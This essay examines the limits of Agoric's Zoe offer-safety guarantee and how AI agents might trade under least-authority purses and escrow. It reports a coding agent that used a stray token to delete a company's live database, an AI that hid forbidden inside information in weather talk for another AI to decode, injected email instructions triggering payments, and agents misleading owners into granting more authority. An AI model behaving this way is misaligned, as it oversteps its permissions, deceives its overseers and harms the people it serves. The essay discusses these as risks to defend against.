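### Where the guarantee stops

Zoe enforces the terms a trader states, even foolish ones. In the developer's guide, Alice sells 250 AlphaCoins for 500 BetaCoins. If she typed 50 by mistake, a contract could take all 250 AlphaCoins for 50 BetaCoins and Zoe would allow it. If she left out `want`, Agoric would treat her offer as satisfied even if she received nothing, so a contract could take everything she gave. The rule also doesn't determine who gets a surplus. If Bob in the earlier example offered 6 of B instead of 4, a contract could give Alice her 4, give Bob his 10 of A, and keep the other 2 of B for its owner. Both traders would get what they asked for, but anyone who expected a fair price would still have to read the contract.

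The rule about what Alice gets does not set when she gets it, so she can still face delays. A trader who can leave on demand does not have to wait for a slow contract, but one who accepted a stricter exit rule may have to. Contracts can also crash. *How Zoe Ensures You Won't Leave Empty Handed*, an early Agoric article, describes a plan for Zoe to detect the crash and pay everyone out, which Agoric had designed but not yet built into its test network. The chain can also stop. According to Agoric's 2026 release notes for upgrade 23, the chain halts at an agreed point and all validators then need to install the new software. Even if the upgrade goes smoothly, Alice cannot withdraw during the halt, and prices elsewhere may move against her.

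Issuers remain a risk, as they were in 2013. In a GitHub discussion of Zoe, *Limited Risk from Bad Issuers*, a developer believes that an offer stays safe if it does not directly involve a badly behaved issuer, even when the same contract deals with one. The developer calls the protection "partial" for offers that mix good and bad issuers, and says that the team had not yet stated what it guaranteed and that Zoe did not yet provide the proposed guarantees about paying out the good assets. If Alice wants only tokens from a dishonest issuer, Zoe can check that she receives the right number of them but cannot ensure that they are worth anything.

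Agoric publishes the code that enforces the rule, along with tests for unusual cases. Outsiders can look for faults in it, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. The February 2026 announcement lists "audited, isolated execution suitable for institutions" among the plans for Ymax.

In the simple swap, Zoe can guarantee a refund because it holds the assets and controls the payout. Ymax, however, sends a user's money out to earn interest, for example to Aave on the blockchain Arbitrum or to Compound on Ethereum, according to Agoric's *#111 Ymax Portfolio Contract Beta Deployment*. One can infer that offer safety no longer covers money once it has left escrow for another chain, so Zoe could not refund a deposit that Aave lost.

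Agoric offers other protections there. Mihailescu says that programs outside the chain, some of them using AI, plan where the money should go, while smart contracts enforce safety on the chain. Agoric adds that users keep custody and authorise every action. These protections depend on the particular Ymax contracts, whereas offer safety was meant to spare users from having to trust the particular contract. The Ymax contracts can also change. In *Ymax Portfolio Contract Beta Deployment*, Agoric asked the chain's voters to send it a control object that can deploy and upgrade the contracts. That object is itself a capability, and Ymax users have to trust whoever holds it.

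## AI agents as parties to contracts, 2022 to 2026

In Ymax, AI helps plan where money should go, and smart contracts limit what can happen to it. A similar arrangement could suit an AI agent that buys or negotiates for its owner. There is no known talk, post or paper in which Tulloh discusses AI agents, so the argument relies on papers he co-wrote and on statements Miller and Tribble made without him.

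### What Miller and Tribble said about AI

Miller and Tribble made their remarks at workshops of the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports early-stage technology. Miller's October 2022 talk was mainly about security. He argued that people solve problems together through institutions, but that the infrastructure behind this cooperation is extremely insecure. According to Duettmann and King's summary in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, the human effort needed to exploit the flaws had limited the damage so far, but AI was already changing that.

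By July 2023 Miller was asking how AI systems might deal with each other. He spoke at the workshop described in *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023). According to Foresight Institute's summary, he drew on James Madison, a drafter of the United States constitution, who did not count on finding good rulers and wanted institutions that would keep each other in check. Miller contrasted this with the view that a single AI system will take over. He proposed object capabilities as one way to secure dealings among AI systems, and listed usable security and informed consent among the remaining challenges.

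Tribble's talk of May 2024, "Smart Contracts and AI", came closer to discussing agents that make deals. Tribble said that smart contracts could let diverse AI systems, like strangers, cooperate safely while preserving security and privacy. The summary in Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) describes no experiment. Agoric helped sponsor the workshop, so Tribble had a commercial interest in the idea.

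At the 2022 workshop, Henry de Valence of Penumbra Labs argued that markets lose value whenever they leak information unnecessarily. If the other side can read the minimum in an agent's proposal to Zoe, it knows how far it can bargain the agent down.

### From a task to an enforced deal

One can infer from Tulloh's papers and the Agoric platform how AI agents could make deals, though the papers do not spell this out. The owner would give the agent only the authority its task needs, and the agent would commit to a deal by placing assets in escrow. The other side would not have to trust the agent's motives, because the contract would enforce the terms.

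Miller's own closest writing on this is Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, his book with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson. The three apply the six tools of decision alignment to AI, and expect the reasoning to hold for more advanced systems because it should not depend much on the agent's intelligence.

That seems right for some of the tools and doubtful for others. A purse with 100 units holds 100 units whoever has it. But it gets harder to choose an agent by its reputation, or to watch what it does, when the agent is clever enough to look trustworthy. If so, owners of very capable agents would have to rely more on limiting the agents' rights and less on judging their character.

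Miller, Duettmann and Peterson use a deal between AI agents to show why escrow matters. Alice and Bob want to share their work, and each publishes an agent's instructions. Alice's agent will transfer her part as soon as Bob has contributed his, and Bob's agent will release his part within an hour of receiving hers. Each side can check the other's rule, but if the agents follow these rules literally, nothing happens, because each waits for the other to go first. With escrow, both could deposit their parts, and the contract would release them together.

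The agents could also escape the deadlock by each acting on a proof of what the other will do. The chapter cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents that can read each other's source code might cooperate where people would normally expect them not to. But such proofs are much harder to produce for a large trained network than for a short program. Escrow is less demanding because Alice has to understand the contract but not Bob's agent.

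### An agent with a purse of 100

Suppose an owner has 5,000 units of a currency and wants an agent to buy a concert ticket. Using purses like those in the 2013 paper, the owner creates an empty purse, moves 100 units into it and gives it to the agent. The owner keeps the main purse, which now holds 4,900. If a seller deceives the agent, or a hidden instruction on a web page misleads it, the owner can lose at most 100 units.

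Refilling the purse raises the limit on what the owner can lose. If the owner's software tops it up to 100 every morning, a seller who fools the agent every day can take 3,000 in 30 days. Losses can also add up across agents. Fifty agents with 100 each can lose only 100 apiece, but if they are all copies of one model, they may all fall for the same trick and lose the whole 5,000.

Offer safety would stop a contract from keeping the 100 without supplying the ticket. But suppose a seller persuades the agent that a worthless token, X, is just as good, and the agent offers 100 for one X. The contract supplies one X, so the terms of the proposal are met and Zoe allows the deal. The owner has lost 100 even though every component worked correctly, because offer safety protects the stated terms, not the owner's wishes.

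In 2016, Miller and Tulloh described this hazard in user interfaces, where software may do what the user asks for instead of what the user wants. An AI agent adds another place for this mistake, because the owner has to explain the wish to the agent and the agent has to turn it into a proposal.

Least authority offers a partial remedy, although the papers do not apply it to this case. Instead of the purse, the owner could give the agent an object that accepts only proposals to buy a ticket for this concert from a named issuer, for at most 100. The agent could still choose among sellers, but it could not buy X. If the concert sold out, it also could not buy a ticket for the following night, even if the owner would be happy with one. Miller and Tulloh also warn that an agent whose rights are too narrow cannot do what the principal asks.

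### Agents with broad permissions

In their 2017 slides, Miller and Tulloh compare two ways of organising work. Employers and in-house software teams choose carefully whom they let in, then rely on trust and informal instructions. Parcel services and software that isolates plug-ins (add-ons that may come from strangers) are open to almost anyone, so they need defences and precise requests. A company that gives an AI agent free access to its systems is treating it like an employee.

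DZone's *Designing Safe Agent Permissions* reports founder Jer Crane's account of how a coding agent, with no attacker involved, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS in nine seconds in April 2026. PocketOS sells software to car-rental firms. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging system, a copy used for testing, when its credentials did not match. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to make the deletion. The token carried blanket permissions for the company's hosting service.

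PocketOS lost data, not money, so a spending limit would not have helped. Least authority could have helped by restricting the token to the job it was created for and the agent to the files its task needed. Restricting file access matters even in a system built on capabilities. Code inside Hardened JavaScript cannot search for a reference that nobody gave it, but across a network the 2013 design relies on secret web addresses, and an agent that can read every file may find some of them.

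The weakness is not limited to PocketOS, though one incident doesn't show how often this happens. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audits the frameworks that developers use to build agents. He finds that common default settings let an agent use any tool it has, while agents read untrusted content and hold tools for payments, email and infrastructure. ("Capability" in his title does not mean an object capability.) The result is a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. For example, an agent with a payment tool might follow instructions in an email to refund a stranger.

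The `cat` example from 2005 suggests an answer, because in it the request itself supplies the authority. The stranger's email supplies none, so it should not be able to trigger a payment. This is hard to arrange with a language model, because the same model reads the email and decides how to use the tool. An owner could divide the work so that the agent reading the mail cannot spend money and can only pass on a refund request for someone else to approve. This protects the money but is somewhat less convenient.

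### Identity, liability and oversight

The AI industry now recommends least authority under its older name, least privilege. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists it among the controls available to companies that deploy agents, alongside sandboxes, monitoring and audit logs. It adds that merchants and websites may be able to detect the limits of an agent's authority. For payments, the 2013 design already lets merchants test this by trying to deposit the money.

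Other proposals address matters that escrow leaves out, including identity. In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, an interview by Filan (2024), Chan discusses IDs for agents and separate channels for them. An ID could work like a car's number plate, which lets people report a dangerous driver they have never met.

Identity matters because contracts have gaps, which people fill with shared norms, as Miller, Duettmann and Peterson point out. Someone who exploits a gap may feel ashamed, and others may refuse to hire that person again. The three doubt that anyone can easily build an artificial agent that feels such consequences. Refusing to deal with the agent again would still work, but only if it cannot come back under another name.

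A purse sets a technical limit on what an agent can pay, but the agent may still be able to commit its owner legally to more. Suppose the ticket-buying agent, whose purse is capped at 100, emails a hotel and agrees to hire a function room for 3,000. Neither the purse nor Zoe prevents this, because no money moves. A court might still hold the owner to the agreement if the hotel had good reason to think the agent was authorized to make it.

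Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat such matters as open questions for economists and ask what institutions markets with AI agents would need to work well. They also use incomplete contracts as an analogy for alignment. The analogy fits the ticket example, in which the owner never thought to rule out token X.

In the thesis for the Scaling Trust programme at the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) envisages agents as "faithful representatives" that keep adjusting to people's preferences and can find partners, negotiate and verify results for them. Such an agent would account for what its owner actually wants, which offer safety does not. Obadia also includes the physical world. Zoe can confirm that a token changed hands, but if the agent buys a fridge, someone or something else has to confirm that a working fridge arrived.

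Oversight of the agents themselves could come from what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets. In the Foresight Institute chapter's account, a group of interested parties sets standards, and evaluators check whether an AI model meets them without learning its inner workings. Miller, Duettmann and Peterson admit that the privacy technology for this is still too expensive for large-scale use.

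The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals that ARIA and Google DeepMind also fund, gives context for the contract approach. Most current systems with several agents belong to a single owner, who can set the rules. Agents with different owners are now beginning to interact on shared infrastructure, where making each model safe is not enough. Escrow is most useful between these agents. It could be one component of the infrastructure, but it would not replace IDs, courts or evaluators.

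### Harms outside the contract

Many of the harms people fear from AI do not involve a deal. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, for example, makes no proposal and puts nothing in escrow. A deal that both sides want can also hurt other people. If one agent sells stolen medical records to another, both get what they asked for, but the sale can harm the patients, who were not parties to the contract.

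Miller and his co-authors answer the first problem by arguing that an AI's pursuit of more resources is harmless if it can get them only through voluntary exchange, and that the danger is its ability to act on others without their consent. They would therefore combine contracts with computer security that holds however intelligent the attacker is, and with physical defences in which many parties watch each other.

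This makes the contracts part of a larger plan, the rest of which is far from finished. The chapter's discussion of AI starts from the hypothetical that computer security is already solved, but Miller described it as extremely bad in his 2022 talk. Until security improves, a capable agent could also get what it is after by means other than voluntary exchange. Better security for the two traders wouldn't help the patients, because it would only make the sale of their records more reliable. The patients need a law against the sale and someone able to enforce it.

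### Collusion and persuasion

Agents may also cooperate in undesirable ways, such as by passing hidden signals. The chapter describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI gave general investment advice while holding damaging inside information about Microsoft. Its instructions forbade it to reveal the information but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers understood little from this, but a second AI worked out the message and changed its investment advice accordingly. The example shows that hidden signals are possible, but it does not show that agents in real markets use them.

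Zoe would not detect a cartel. If ten sellers' agents secretly agree to charge 100 for something that costs 40 to make, every buyer who offers 100 still gets the goods. Smart contracts could even strengthen the cartel by having each seller put down a deposit that it forfeits if it cuts its price. Miller, Duettmann and Peterson warn more generally that AI agents might "out-cooperate" humans because they can make more binding commitments.

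They put their hope in a system with many small players pursuing different goals, where each has a reason to uphold the rules that let it trade with the others. AI systems can also help to control other AI systems, as Eric Drexler suggested in the 1980s. A new seller that charges 60 would break the cartel if it can enter the market and does not run on the same model as the other ten. If all the sellers and monitors are copies of a few models, there may be far fewer independent players than there seem to be.

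An agent can also get past the limits of least authority by asking its owner for more authority. It might say, truthfully or not, that it lost a bargain because the purse held only 100. The limit then depends on the owner's judgement. In 2023 Miller listed both usable security and informed consent as challenges, so he did not regard this as settled.

A good defence is to make the limit slow to change. Miller and his co-authors admire the American constitution for accepting delay in exchange for safety, and write that "friction is a feature, not a bug". An owner could require a day's wait and a second person's approval before any purse grows beyond 100. This would stop a sudden appeal from succeeding. It would do less against an agent that is honest and useful for months, because the owner would have good evidence for trusting it with more and might willingly drop the precautions.

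### Trade between unequal parties

Voluntary trade may not protect people who are far weaker than the AI systems they deal with. Miller, Duettmann and Peterson acknowledge that humans have not treated weaker species well. They blame the lack of a voluntary framework between humans and other animals, and think people can still set up such a framework with the AI systems they build. But they concede that the shared expectation of voluntary dealing could collapse if a single entity grew so large that the rest of the world was not much bigger.

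Their argument that strong AI systems would still want to trade relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from specialising even if one is better at everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can produce 100 reports or 100 designs in an hour, and a person can produce 4 reports or 1 design. The person spends an hour writing 4 reports and swaps them for 2 designs, twice as many as they could make alone in that hour. The AI spends 72 seconds making the 2 designs instead of 144 seconds writing the 4 reports.

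Both sides gain, but the AI gains only 72 seconds. If explaining the job and checking the reports takes longer than that, the AI does better alone. An AI ten times faster at both tasks would save just 7.2 seconds. Comparative advantage therefore shows that a beneficial trade can exist, not that it will be worth the trouble or that the person will earn enough to live on.

People also agree to bad deals. A person who can be talked into paying 100 for token X is no safer than the agent was, and a more capable trader will probably find more of these mistakes to exploit. Miller and his co-authors would rather strengthen people than weaken AI, partly by giving them AI assistants. An assistant that checked every offer could prevent many losses, but its owner would have to rely on its judgement in the cases the owner cannot assess. A cap on the purse would still limit the losses in those cases.
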